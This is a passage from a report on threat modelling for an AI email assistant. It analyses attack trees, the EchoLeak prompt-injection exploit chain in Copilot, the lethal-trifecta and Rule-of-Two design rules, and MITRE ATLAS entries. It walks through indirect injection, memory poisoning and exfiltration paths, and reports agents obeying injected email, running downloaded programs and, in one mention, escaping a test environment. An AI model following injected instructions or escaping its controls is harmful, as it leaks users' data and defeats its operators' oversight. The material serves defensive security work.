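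*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) rejects attack trees for estimating how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks, partly because they might require an impossible number of expert estimates. Instead, experts estimate one joint probability for each of the attacker's broad aims, covering every step towards that aim. This needs fewer numbers and lets experts allow for connections between the steps. But with a single number for "getting in", the retailer could not tell whether to improve its spam filter or its staff login. For one small system, the team can draw the tree and use the probabilities only to compare defences, checking whether the better defence stays ahead when the guesses change.

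### When steps are not independent

The 9% figure assumes that each of the 20 attempts has an independent 5% chance of getting past the restriction on recipients. In practice, the restriction probably either has a gap or doesn't. If the chance of a gap is 5%, and the attacker could use it every time, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 0.05 × 0.85, or about 4%.

The model's behaviour could have a similar effect if one wording in ten always works on it and the rest never do. An attacker who sends the same email 20 times, with outgoing mail unrestricted, then has about a 10% chance of success instead of 85%.

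In both cases a shared cause makes the attempts succeed or fail together, so repeating them helps the attacker less. But when the attacker has to get past several defences, a shared cause can help the attacker. Suppose the retailer puts two filters in front of the assistant, each of which misses one malicious email in ten. If their misses were independent, only one malicious email in a hundred would get past both. If both filters use the same language model, they may miss the same emails, and close to one in ten could get through.

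Wang and colleagues' tests show that the choice of model can be a strong shared cause. They directly asked agents to download a program and run it, as malware does. Claude Haiku 4.5 downloaded the program in all 39 trials and ran it in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded it but didn't run it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, so an average across the three models would not describe any of them. If the retailer's supplier replaced the model, the chance of success could change for every attack on the assistant at once.

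Attackers can also learn between attempts. Suppose an attacker studies the assistant's first ten replies and finds better wording, which raises the chance that the model obeys from 0.1 to 0.5. With outgoing mail unrestricted, each of the next ten attempts has a 45% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of the 20 attempts succeeds rises from 85% to 99.9%.

There is good evidence that this kind of learning matters. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison discusses *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, using attacks that could adjust to each defence over many attempts. In the originally published results, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. The adjusted attacks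 succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and people competing for a $20,000 prize fund beat all 12. A supplier's figure of 0.1 is therefore of little use to the retailer unless the supplier's testers could adjust their attacks as they learned about the defence.

Defenders can learn too. If the retailer blocks a sender after three suspicious emails and the attacker has no other account, the attacker's chance of success falls from 85% to about 25%.

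Independence also fails when two branches of a tree contain the same step. Suppose an attacker wants either a customer's address or the wholesale prices, and both attacks need the same reply to reach the attacker, which has a probability of 0.5. Each attack also has its own step with a probability of 0.5. Calculating from the bottom of the tree up gives 0.25 for each branch and 1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44 for the goal. This is too high because it counts the shared step as two independent steps. The correct answer is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.38.

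Cost estimates can go wrong in the same way, since an AND node would count the price of a shared tool twice. Budde and Stoelinga show that the bottom-up method works on true trees but not on diagrams with shared steps. They give an algorithm for diagrams with shared steps, but it can become very slow on large ones. With only one or two shared steps, the retailer's team can do the calculation by hand. They work out the tree once with the shared step succeeding and once with it failing, then weight the two results by the probability of each case.

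### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is an example of a complete attack path through a real product. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email, files and chats. Researchers at the security company Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, and both companies made it public in June. There is no evidence that anyone used it to attack a customer.

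*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of the attack, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the attack from public sources. In general terms, it worked as follows.

1. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions. A filter for prompt injection let it through because it read like a message to a person.
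2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the search component passed the email to the model together with internal information.
3. The model followed the instructions and put confidential information into a web address in its answer.
4. A second filter should have removed outside links, but it didn't recognise the format of this one and passed the answer to the employee's browser.
5. The browser tried to load the address as an image. It accepted images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The service sent the address, with the confidential information in it, to the outsider's server.

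The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email.

Schneider (2026) says in the summary of a conference talk, *Vier grüne Häkchen, trotzdem gehackt* ("Four green ticks, hacked anyway"), that every component had passed its security review and that the attack lay in the path between them. The lesson about paths is sound, but in EchoLeak the components also had faults. Both filters missed something they were there to catch, and a more thorough review of the second might have found the format it didn't recognise. The path made these faults serious, because a link that gets past a filter does little harm unless somebody can put a secret in it.

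Keeping outside email out of the model's input whenever Copilot answers from internal information would have stopped the attack. Ravia regards the mixing of the two as the central fault, and Reddy and Gujral write that under such a rule the attack "fails by design". However, in a table of defences that is theoretical because they ran no experiments, they list a weaker version, using only internal sources by default, as failing to stop the automatic leak. A strict rule would also make Copilot less useful, because an employee could no longer ask it to compare a supplier's email with an internal budget.

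Microsoft could also have stopped the approved service from fetching outside addresses. That would have blocked the automatic leak by this route, but an employee who clicked the link could still have sent the information out. Customers could not have made either change, as Ravia knows of no setting that would have prevented the attack. A company that buys an assistant therefore has to ask the supplier about attack paths inside the product.

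### Two rules for dangerous combinations

Drawing a tree takes time, so developers also use short rules to spot a dangerous design. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content to have the agent send the private data out. In a short post on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, Willison (2025) counts EchoLeak as an example.

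Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a bank balance. An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. At a minimum, a person or another reliable check should approve what it does.

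The mailbox assistant breaks both rules because it reads strangers' email, opens customer records, and sends replies and refunds. The retailer cannot remove [A], reading strangers' email, because its customers are strangers. Removing one of the other two capabilities gives three possible designs.

| Design | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads email and records, but only drafts replies and refunds for an employee to approve | Passes | Passes, with [A] and [B] | The employee approves a bad draft without reading it |
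| Answers general questions by email, with no records or refunds | Passes | Passes, with [A] and [C] | It gives dangerous advice about a recalled heater |
| Reads email and pays refunds, with no records or replies | Passes | Passes with [A] and [C], unless the payment system counts as sensitive | An email makes it pay repeated false refunds |

The refund design shows the main gap in the trifecta, which covers only the theft of data. Willison acknowledges this gap, and he welcomed Meta's rule because it includes changes of state. But Meta's rule allows an agent to combine untrusted input with changes of state as long as the agent has no access to anything sensitive. Willison later added to the same post that this combination can also do harm and that calling it safe was wrong. The refund design would fail Meta's rule if the retailer treated the payment system as sensitive. Two teams could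 therefore get opposite answers for the same design, depending on how they read "sensitive systems".

The assistant's notes create another gap because they can carry a stranger's words into a later session. Meta applies its rule within a session and treats starting a new session as a way to separate the properties. The team should therefore count the notes as untrustworthy input, even in a session that reads no email.

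Neither rule is meant to cover ordinary mistakes, such as an outdated refund policy. Meta lists agents' mistakes among the risks its rule does not address, and warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail. The rules are most useful at the start of a session, when the team can check a design against them in a minute and then draw trees for whatever remains.

#### Splitting the work among several agents

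Having one agent read email and another pay refunds may not be enough for a retailer to satisfy the Rule of Two. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) shows why, using a test system of five agents that pays a firm's suppliers. One agent only reads email. The other four see private information and can take actions, but cannot read email. Each agent satisfies the Rule of Two on its own.

The agents pass text to one another, though, so instructions in an email can reach agents that never open the mailbox. Alhindi therefore checks the whole team. Let R(U) be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, R(P) the set that private data can reach, and F(a) the functions that agent a can use. The team breaks the rule if

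there is an agent a in both R(U) and R(P) such that F(a) includes a function that changes state or sends something out.

By this test, four of the five agents were at risk. Alhindi then ran the team 40 times with a malicious email in the mailbox. The email's instructions reached the coordinating agent in 23 runs, and in seven of those it changed a supplier's bank details. No money went to the attacker, because the team had already approved the invoices with the old details. Later payments could have gone to the wrong account.

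### Choke points

Alhindi fixed the team by replacing one component, the agent that read email, with a simple program that used no language model. The program extracted the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each message and discarded the rest. In another 40 runs, the instructions reached no agent and no bank details changed. On their own, 40 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%, but the design is a better reason for confidence because no model saw the attacker's sentences. The experiment covered one team, one malicious email and one small, older model (GPT-4o mini), so the seven failures in the original team are weak evidence of the rate elsewhere.

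The email reader was a *choke point*, a step that many attack paths share, where one defence can block them all. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Question 2*, a guide from the research organisation MITRE, includes a search for such steps under the name "critical path analysis". After drawing an attack tree, the team matches each step to the component where it would happen, then looks for steps and components that several threats have in common. (The guide goes on to match the steps to entries in a catalogue of attacker techniques.)

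In the mailbox assistant, several paths to a customer's home address end with an outgoing email. An attacker might hide instructions in an attachment. Someone might forge the customer's email address and ask for the reply to go elsewhere. The model might open the wrong order by mistake and tell one customer where another lives. Restricting replies to the email address in the record that the assistant opened would block all three. It would not stop a thief with an employee's login or a former partner who reads the customer's mailbox, because neither needs the assistant to write to a new address.

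Willison lists more than a dozen products with trifecta flaws and reports that the suppliers promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which data could leave.

If many paths depend on one defence, its failure reopens them all. Alhindi gives the example of OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 through a flaw in the only component that connected it to the outside. The retailer should test its restriction on recipients especially hard and keep a second defence behind it, such as letting the tool handler open only the sender's own record. The second defence should not share the first one's weaknesses, so the retailer would do better to put the two checks in separate pieces of ordinary code than to have one language model make both.

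Some harmful actions use the same steps as the agent's proper work, and no choke point separates them. Alhindi also tested agents on simulated banking and office-chat tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests. Attacks succeeded in 48% of runs when the agent could use every function, and in 7% when it could use only those its task required. The test was favourable because Alhindi took the list of required functions from the benchmark's solutions. A retailer has to choose its assistant's tools before it knows what customers will ask. Every attack that still succeeded used only functions the agent needed for its task. About half used the function for sending money, which the agent needed to pay a bill, and named the attacker as the recipient. The mailbox assistant also needs its refund tool, so the retailer still depends on the tool handler to check each refund.

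## How are catalogues of attacker techniques used?

An attack tree contains only the attacks the team thought of. To find what it missed, the team can compare the tree with a technique catalogue, a maintained list of methods that attackers use. The retailer could consult several catalogues, which differ in how much evidence an attack needs before it gets an entry.

### What the catalogues contain

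MITRE ATT&CK covers attacks on computer networks, phones and industrial equipment. MITRE sorts them by *tactic*, the attacker's goal at a particular stage, such as getting in or stealing passwords. Each tactic has *techniques*, the ways to reach that goal, and many techniques have more specific sub-techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks in version 20, released on 13 October. The whole catalogue also describes 182 groups of attackers, 971 pieces of software and 61 campaigns.

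MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the ATT&CK team reads published reports of attacks and matches the attackers' actions to techniques.

MITRE ATLAS uses the same layout for attacks on AI systems. In October 2021 it had 30 techniques, and 14 of its 16 tactics came from ATT&CK, according to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) release notes. The 27 May 2026 release had 101 techniques, according to an archived copy in AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026). CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* explains that some descriptions give about 170 because they include sub-techniques. EC-Council, a training company, also counts 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so these numbers have probably grown.

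ATLAS includes techniques that no criminal has used, because it accepts realistic demonstrations by red teams as well as reports of incidents. Since September 2025, its data have included a maturity level for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three:

- *Feasible* means that the technique has worked in research.
- *Demonstrated* means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI system.
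- *Realized* means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

OWASP publishes two much shorter lists, each with ten risks. One covers language-model applications, and the other covers agents and first appeared in December 2025. The entries include design weaknesses, such as excessive agency, as well as attacks. Volunteers chose the first language-model list in 2023 by proposing threats and voting on them. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that the latest edition of that list still ranks prompt injection first. As the headline suggests, the order doesn't simply follow the number of reported attacks.

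NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The latest final edition dates from 2025. Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents, adds an index of them, and draws on a literature review and conversations with experts. An attack can therefore enter the taxonomy because researchers have studied it, whether or not anyone has used it. The retailer's team would find the taxonomy most useful for agreeing on what terms such as "data poisoning" mean.

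### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO, a framework for agents that the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, organises the system instead of the attacker. The team assigns each component to one of seven layers, then looks for threats in each layer. Using the definitions in the *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, the retailer's team might divide up the mailbox assistant like this:

| Layer | Parts of the mailbox assistant |
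|---|---|
| 1. Foundation model | The supplier's language model |
| 2. Data operations | Internal documents, the assistant's notes, the retailer's standing instructions |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The prompt builder and the tool handler |
| 4. Deployment infrastructure | The mail server, and the computers and network that everything runs on |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The logs, and the web page where employees approve large refunds |
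| 6. Security and compliance | Staff logins, database permissions, stored passwords and keys |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Customers, support staff, the payment company |

This helps a team notice parts it might otherwise skip. For example, the checklist for layer 5 includes the capacity of human reviewers. At the retailer, that could lead somebody to ask what would happen if 500 requests for $201 refunds arrived in one afternoon.

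After considering each layer separately, the team considers seven patterns that cross layers. One combines overloading human reviewers with manipulating their trust. Another is the confused deputy, a weakness that David C sees in every language model.

Sorting threats by layer can also misplace a problem. The checklist puts prompt injection under layer 1, which the retailer's supplier controls. But the hostile text comes from someone in layer 7, and the checks that limit the damage are in layer 3. If the team gave each layer to a different specialist, everyone might leave prompt injection to the supplier.

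Threat modelling with MAESTRO still requires a catalogue. For each layer, the team reviews a list of known agent threats before considering the system's own actors, boundaries and assets.

### The Center's procedure

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense recommends the opposite order, with the team's own ideas first. Its guide illustrates the five-step procedure with AMPS, a fictional medical device that pairs with a patient's phone and collects sensor data, including the patient's location.

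1. *Draw an attack tree.* The team takes the theft of location data as the goal and lists ways to achieve it. It can talk to colleagues, read research and watch conference talks, but it doesn't yet rank the threats.
2. *Translate the tree into catalogue entries.* In one branch, the attacker gets into the patient's online account. The team matches this to an ATT&CK technique, Browser Session Hijacking. If it comes across a relevant technique that it had not considered, it adds that to the tree. A step with no matching entry stays in.
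3. *Gather techniques that attackers have used.* The guide suggests four sources: attacks on the same technology, groups that target the industry, malicious software, and campaigns against the industry. For AMPS, a search for "medical" leads to a criminal group called FIN7, and a search for "Azure", the device's cloud platform, leads to two programs.
4. *Overlay the two sets.* ATT&CK Navigator, a free tool, can colour the techniques that appear in both.
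5. *Add what is missing.* The team examines each technique that appears only in the evidence and decides whether it belongs in the tree.

A team with little time can limit the third step to attacks on its own technology, but it should include attackers with different goals. A gang that broke into a hospital to demand a ransom may have used a login trick that would also reveal a patient's location. The guide also points out that attackers often break into one company to reach its customers or partners.

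*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) does something like the third step for a whole industry. It sorts 333 ATT&CK techniques into tiers, with the top tier for those that attackers use most. A technique qualifies for that tier if it has at least ten recorded users, or at least six if ATT&CK lists two or fewer data sources for detecting it. The retailer could not justify that much work for one feature, but it could use a similar ranking if somebody published one for retail.

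### Scoring theory and evidence

After the overlay, the team may have dozens of techniques. As an optional step, the Center suggests giving each one separate scores for theory and evidence.

A technique gets one point for each of the seven theory factors it meets. The first three are whether somebody has proposed it in a paper, whether somebody has demonstrated it, and whether tools for it are publicly available. The next two are whether known vulnerabilities affect the team's technology and whether the technique leads to a critical asset. The last two are whether it passes through a choke point on the system diagram and whether it passes through one in the attack tree.

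The evidence factors concern actual use, including use by a group that targets the industry, reported attacks with public tools, and past use against the same technology. Some have time limits. A campaign counts only if it took place in the last 90 days, and a vulnerability only if it was disclosed in the last 30.

The guide's example, the theft of patient data from AMPS over Bluetooth, meets six of the seven theory factors. Researchers had published a set of Bluetooth flaws called SweynTooth, with working code, and the Bluetooth link carries patient data across a trust boundary. The seventh factor, a choke point in the attack tree, is doubtful because an attacker could get the same data from the patient's online account.

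Only one of the five evidence factors applied. There were reports of attackers exploiting Bluetooth, but groups that target healthcare had generally not done so, there were very few Bluetooth campaigns, and no major flaw had been disclosed in the past 30 days. The technique was rated medium priority because the theoretical case for it was strong but the evidence was weak.

The guide lists six evidence factors, but the example seems to omit past use against the same technology. Including it would make the score one or two out of six, which would probably not change the priority.

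A bigger problem is that the technique and the flaw don't match well. The ATT&CK entry covers attackers who already have stolen data and send it out over Bluetooth instead of their usual channel. SweynTooth lets an attacker crash a device or get past its security. Evidence that attackers do one is weak evidence that they do the other, so a team should read the whole entry before counting it as a match.

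The theory factors also overlap. A single paper with working code can earn the first three points, so a high score may depend on one source. The Center presents the scores as a rough guide and advises teams to rank groups of techniques instead of individual ones. It also allows a team with new or specialised technology to give each piece of evidence more weight, because less evidence will be available.

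### One path through the mailbox assistant

The retailer's team can try this on the branch of its tree in which an email makes the assistant reveal a customer's new address. ATLAS is the better catalogue for this branch because it has more entries on agents. MITRE added or revised most of the entries below in September 2025. *SoK*, which sorts prompt injections by type, includes the first in its list of current entries.

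| Step in the team's tree | ATLAS entry | What the team should check |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker emails instructions to the assistant | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Whether other public forms, such as delivery notes, feed the same prompt |
| The model follows the instructions | LLM Prompt Injection | Whether testers could adjust their wording after each failure |
| The tool handler runs a lookup for the attacker | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Whether it refuses to open other customers' records |
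| The lookup returns the address | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | Whether the assistant needs the address at all |
| The reply carries the address to the attacker | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Whether replies can go to an address outside the record |

So far the catalogue has mostly given the team new names for steps it already had. The overlay is more useful because it shows two entries that are not in the tree.

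The first technique is Discover AI Agent Configuration: Tool Definitions. Before attacking, someone could send a friendly email asking what the assistant can look up, and the answer might save them days of guessing. The team adds this as an optional first step and decides to test what the assistant reveals about its tools.

The second is AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory. An attacker could forge an email from the customer saying that her brother handles her deliveries and may have her address. The assistant saves this in its notes. A week later, the attacker writes in as the brother and asks where to send a parcel. A filter that searches each email for suspicious instructions might pass both messages, since neither contains an obvious one. Sending replies only to the email address in the customer's record would still prevent the leak.

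ATT&CK is more useful for the branch in which the attacker logs in to the staff website. The team had assumed that the attacker would need an employee's password and a code from the employee's phone, for a total of $1,700. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) lists the theft of app-specific passwords among the additions in version 20. These passwords let a program sign in to an account without the phone code. If staff accounts allow them, the attacker may not need the code, and the branch could cost much less than $1,700. The engineers can check in a few minutes whether staff accounts allow them.

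The team can then score the email path. Researchers have proposed and demonstrated prompt injection, and anyone can download ready-made attacks. The path leads to customer records and passes through choke points on the diagram (the prompt builder) and in the tree (the outgoing reply). Nobody has published a vulnerability in the retailer's own software, so the theory score is six out of seven. Suppose the team finds one report of criminals using a public tool for prompt injection, but nothing recent involving a retailer or the same technology. The evidence score is then one out of six.

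That puts the path close to the Bluetooth example, at medium priority. But the team rated a similar email attack as highly feasible. A new product has no history of attacks, so the team should give more weight to feasibility and harm, and check for new reports in a few months.

A team that has several attack paths can also look for catalogue entries that recur across them. Analysts at the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) did this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. They matched attack patterns to ATLAS entries, diagrammed the order of the steps, and identified the techniques that were choke points.

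### Should the team read the catalogue first?

A team has most reason to read a catalogue first when none of its members has heard of attacks such as indirect prompt injection. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise". A catalogue would also give the team something to start from, whereas the Ministry of Justice started with a blank page.

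Starting from a catalogue also makes a team's choices easier to check. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) argues that when people pick techniques by hand, their reasons stay implicit, which makes the coverage hard to justify. A team that works through ATLAS can show an auditor which entries it rejected and why.

The objection to starting with a catalogue is that people who have just read a list tend to look for what is on it. Experts do this too, like the security specialists who borrowed their list of threats from a talk. Support staff who know the customers raised the threat from a violent former partner. Nobody would get it from ATLAS, which classifies methods and not personal motives. If the session opened with 101 techniques for attacking AI, the support clerk might decide that the meeting was for specialists and say nothing.

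The Center's order protects the team's own ideas and can capture possible attacks that nobody has yet reported. However, it relies on the team knowing enough to draw a reasonable first tree. The MAESTRO order requires less knowledge, but the first tree may then look a lot like the catalogue. Both recommendations are based on reasoning, not on a comparison of teams that tried each order.

A mixed team can learn how attacks work before reading a list of them. The facilitator could spend five minutes showing how a sentence in an email can steer a model, because half the team could not contribute otherwise. The facilitator could also introduce MAESTRO's layers early, since they name parts of the system rather than attacks. People would then write their own notes, and a security analyst would go through the catalogue afterwards.

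The scribe should mark which threats came from the catalogue. If nearly all the useful ones did, the team needs more help at the start and could read the catalogue earlier next time. If none did, the analyst may be able to skim it in future.

### Limits of the catalogues

New attacks take time to appear in the catalogues. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* highlights nine additions in version 20 of ATT&CK, including prompt injection. Version 20 came out 16 months after EchoLeak became public. ATLAS was quicker, and had entries for poisoned memory and for data theft through an agent's tools within about three months of EchoLeak.

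ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 to 101 the following May, so a threat model that was up to date in the autumn was well out of date by spring. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes monthly releases and rapid reports on major incidents, both intended to get new information out sooner. A team should record which release it used so that it can check only the changes next time.

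Categories change as well. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into two (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), but the May release of ATLAS still had the old one. The links between the catalogues are also incomplete. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* found explicit cross-references in ATLAS for only 33 of the 333 ATT&CK techniques it covered, and had to infer broader matches for the rest.

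The delay matters less for the ordinary parts of a system. Criminals now use AI agents to automate break-ins, but CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says these tools have not changed the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target, only let them work faster, against more organisations and by more routes. This is a good reason to keep using ATT&CK for the mail server and the staff login. It doesn't show how complete ATLAS is, because CISA was describing attacks carried out with AI, not attacks on AI systems.

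Catalogues also depend on what people report. If a retailer accepts its losses from a fraud and tells nobody, MITRE can't learn from it. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for contributing to the latest phase of work on ATLAS. Five are banks and none is mainly a retailer. MITRE developed the first set of agent techniques with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. The entries can still be correct, but contributors are likely to know most about the systems they run or sell products for.

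These catalogues do not cover accidents or ordinary lies about cracked lamps, although MITRE's separate Fight Fraud Framework covers fraudsters' methods.

Users can now filter ATLAS by maturity, which makes its mixture of laboratory work and real incidents easier to manage. But a team that kept only realized techniques would discard the newest attacks, which may be the ones its new product is most exposed to. A single incident is also enough for a technique to count as realized, even if the AI system involved had nothing in common with the mailbox assistant.

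Matching a threat to a catalogue entry adds no evidence that anyone has carried out the attack. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) lists 43 ways to tamper with an agent's stored state and links them to concepts in ATLAS, ATT&CK and OWASP's work on agents, but notes that these links "are not themselves empirical attack observations". Official-looking codes can make a brainstormed list of threats look like a record of incidents, so the retailer's team should put the maturity level next to the code.

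The mitigations in ATLAS also have to be adapted to each system. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* notes that they are deliberately independent of any technology, so someone has to decide what would show that a particular system has them. At the retailer, advice to limit an agent's permissions might become a ticket to restrict which records the agent can look up, with a test that tries to open another customer's record.

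## Does aiming for a complete list find more of the threats that matter?

Comparing an attack tree with a catalogue can reveal attacks that a team missed, but the team still has to decide when to stop looking. Practitioners disagree about whether the team should list every threat or concentrate on the credible ones, and researchers have run only a few relevant studies.

### The case for listing everything

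People tend to think of threats they have already heard of or find interesting. A fixed procedure makes them examine the dull parts of the diagram too. If the table lists repudiation at the tool handler, the team has to consider it, and somebody will ask whether the logs link each refund to the email that led to it, even if nobody would have thought to ask otherwise.

The work is also repeatable. Two teams with the same diagram and the same threat types will ask the same questions, even if they answer them differently. When the retailer gives the assistant a new tool, the engineers can see which questions are new and focus on those.

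Like a catalogue, a complete list also lets an auditor see which threats the team rejected and why. In *So, what even is Threat Modelling?*, a guide from the security company NCC Group, James explains that compliance staff want completeness because they must show that somebody has assessed every system and that the business has accepted the remaining risk. James thinks this is critical for conversations with a company's board, but has also seen plenty of fully compliant systems that were "fundamentally insecure".

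Listing every threat first also makes a team less likely to dismiss one too early, a mistake it might never discover if it concentrated on credible threats.

### How the list grows

When a team applies STRIDE to every element of a diagram, a standard table limits the questions, because some threat types make little sense for some elements. For the email-processing system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied, the count would be:

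| Element | Threat types to consider | Number in the system | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | All six | 10 | 60 |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 7 | 21 |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 27 | 81 |
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | 46 | 166 |

That is fewer than the 276 combinations of every element with every type, but would still take nearly 14 hours at five minutes each. Adding OWASP's ten risks for each of the four AI-assisted processes would bring the total to 206.

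Data flows account for almost half of the 166, and their number can grow faster than that of any other element on a diagram. Among n other elements there could be as many as n(n − 1) one-way flows, so doubling the elements could roughly quadruple the flows. Real systems have far fewer flows, but the number still rises as elements are added. The mailbox assistant has three processes, four data stores and four external entities. If it also has 15 data flows, the team has 18 + 12 + 8 + 45 = 83 combinations to consider. Letting the assistant book a courier would add one external entity and two flows, which would create eight more combinations.

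Each combination can cover several concrete threats. The STRIDE reference book has a tree of them for each combination, with up to 20 for denial of service. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) calculated how many of these threats applied to diagrams that students had drawn. The diagrams averaged about 14 elements and 214 threats. At the same rate, the 46-element system would have about 700 threats.

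The book suggests a shortcut called reduction, in which the team analyses similar elements once, as a group. This saves a lot of time but can hide important differences. For example, the prompt builder receives emails through one data flow and order prices through another. A team that treated the two as one flow would overlook that strangers write the emails and the retailer's own software writes the prices.

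### The case for concentrating on credible threats

If the retailer's team spent a 90-minute session on its 83 combinations, each would get just over a minute. That is enough time to write "someone could tamper with the email", but not to work out what a tampered email could make the assistant do.

A long list also takes work after the session, because somebody has to read it, rank it and decide what to fix. James describes organisations "drowning in vulnerability reports" as they try to fix thousands of separate problems. Many rank problems by CVSS, a standard severity score from 0 to 10. But a weakness that scores 9.8 on an isolated test server can be less dangerous than one that scores 4.5 on the only route to the computer that controls everyone's logins. For James, the goal of threat modelling is to decide what to care about now, "never to fix everything".

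Shostack, in *Fast, Cheap, Good*, argues that researchers and practitioners undervalue quick methods. Many organisations do no security work, so the alternative to a quick method may be no analysis at all. Developers also have limited effort to give to security, and they resist larger requests more. He rejects the belief that the last day of a long analysis will be as useful as the first.

Shostack's main argument is that flaws differ in how much people need to know to find them. He imagines a perfect examiner who finds every flaw that can be found with the available knowledge. This examiner needs knowledge of both the system and security, which takes a lot of work to gather and keep up to date. Some flaws can be found with little of one or both kinds of knowledge, and Shostack calls these *light flaws*. If there are many of them, people without much training can find them quickly and leave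 the experts free to look for the rest.

At the retailer, anyone who reads the plan can notice that nothing limits the number of refunds. An engineer who knows that the assistant rereads its notes needs only a hint about security to see that a false note could cause trouble later. A flaw like EchoLeak is much harder to find, because it requires knowing both how attackers smuggle data out through web addresses and which outside sites the product trusts. A STRIDE table can provide some of the security knowledge but no knowledge of the system, so an outsider who fills in every row could still miss the threat from false notes.

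Shostack concedes that applying STRIDE to every element is less likely to miss problems than applying it to the product as a whole. His account of where flaws lie is a hypothesis, and he mentions that they could instead be spread evenly. He also leaves a flaw's impact out of his criteria for judging methods. A light flaw can be trivial or disastrous, so even if quick methods find light flaws with little effort, they may not find the threats that matter most.

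### What students found with STRIDE

Scandariato and colleagues tested element-by-element STRIDE on 57 master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers. Each team spent about 25 person-hours on the task, roughly half of them writing up the threats.

Two researchers first decided which threats in the STRIDE catalogue applied to the system, then marked the teams' reports. They used two measures:

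precision = correct threats reported ÷ all threats reported

recall = correct threats reported ÷ all real threats

On average, a team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and overlooked 39. The average precision was 0.81 and the average recall was 0.36, so teams trying to be systematic missed nearly two-thirds of the threats. The marking was also generous. Because the teams used reduction, the researchers counted a kind of threat as found if a team described a single example of it.

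In the third year, 16 more students analysed a version of the system that had login and permission controls. Precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.31.

In the two categories with the most omissions, the researchers found no particular threats that students kept forgetting. It seemed to them that the number of threats had overwhelmed the teams. The students didn't seem to realise how much they had missed, and they rated every step of the method as easy or of normal difficulty. Their overconfidence weakens the argument that a complete procedure gives an auditor something to rely on.

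One team did far better than the others. It found 53 of 55 threats, although it also reported 15 incorrect ones. Its diagram was the smallest, with seven elements, but that may not explain the result, because the researchers found no link across the ten teams between diagram size and the number of correct threats. Still, the result shows that a team can come close to a complete list for a small part of a system.

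Some evidence also suggests that STRIDE makes people consider things they would otherwise ignore. The third-year students wrote security requirements before using STRIDE and again afterwards. The first time, all four teams neglected authentication (checking users' identities), although their instructions told them to address it. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that were hard to guess, sessions that expired and monitoring of suspicious logins. STRIDE may not explain all of this improvement, because the students had also spent longer thinking about the system by then, and no other group revised its requirements without STRIDE for comparison.

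These results are hard to apply to the retailer, mainly because recall counts every threat equally. A team with a recall of 0.36 could have found all the serious threats or none of them. The researchers did not rank the threats, so their figures show that the students' lists were incomplete but not how much the omissions mattered.

### Single elements or interactions

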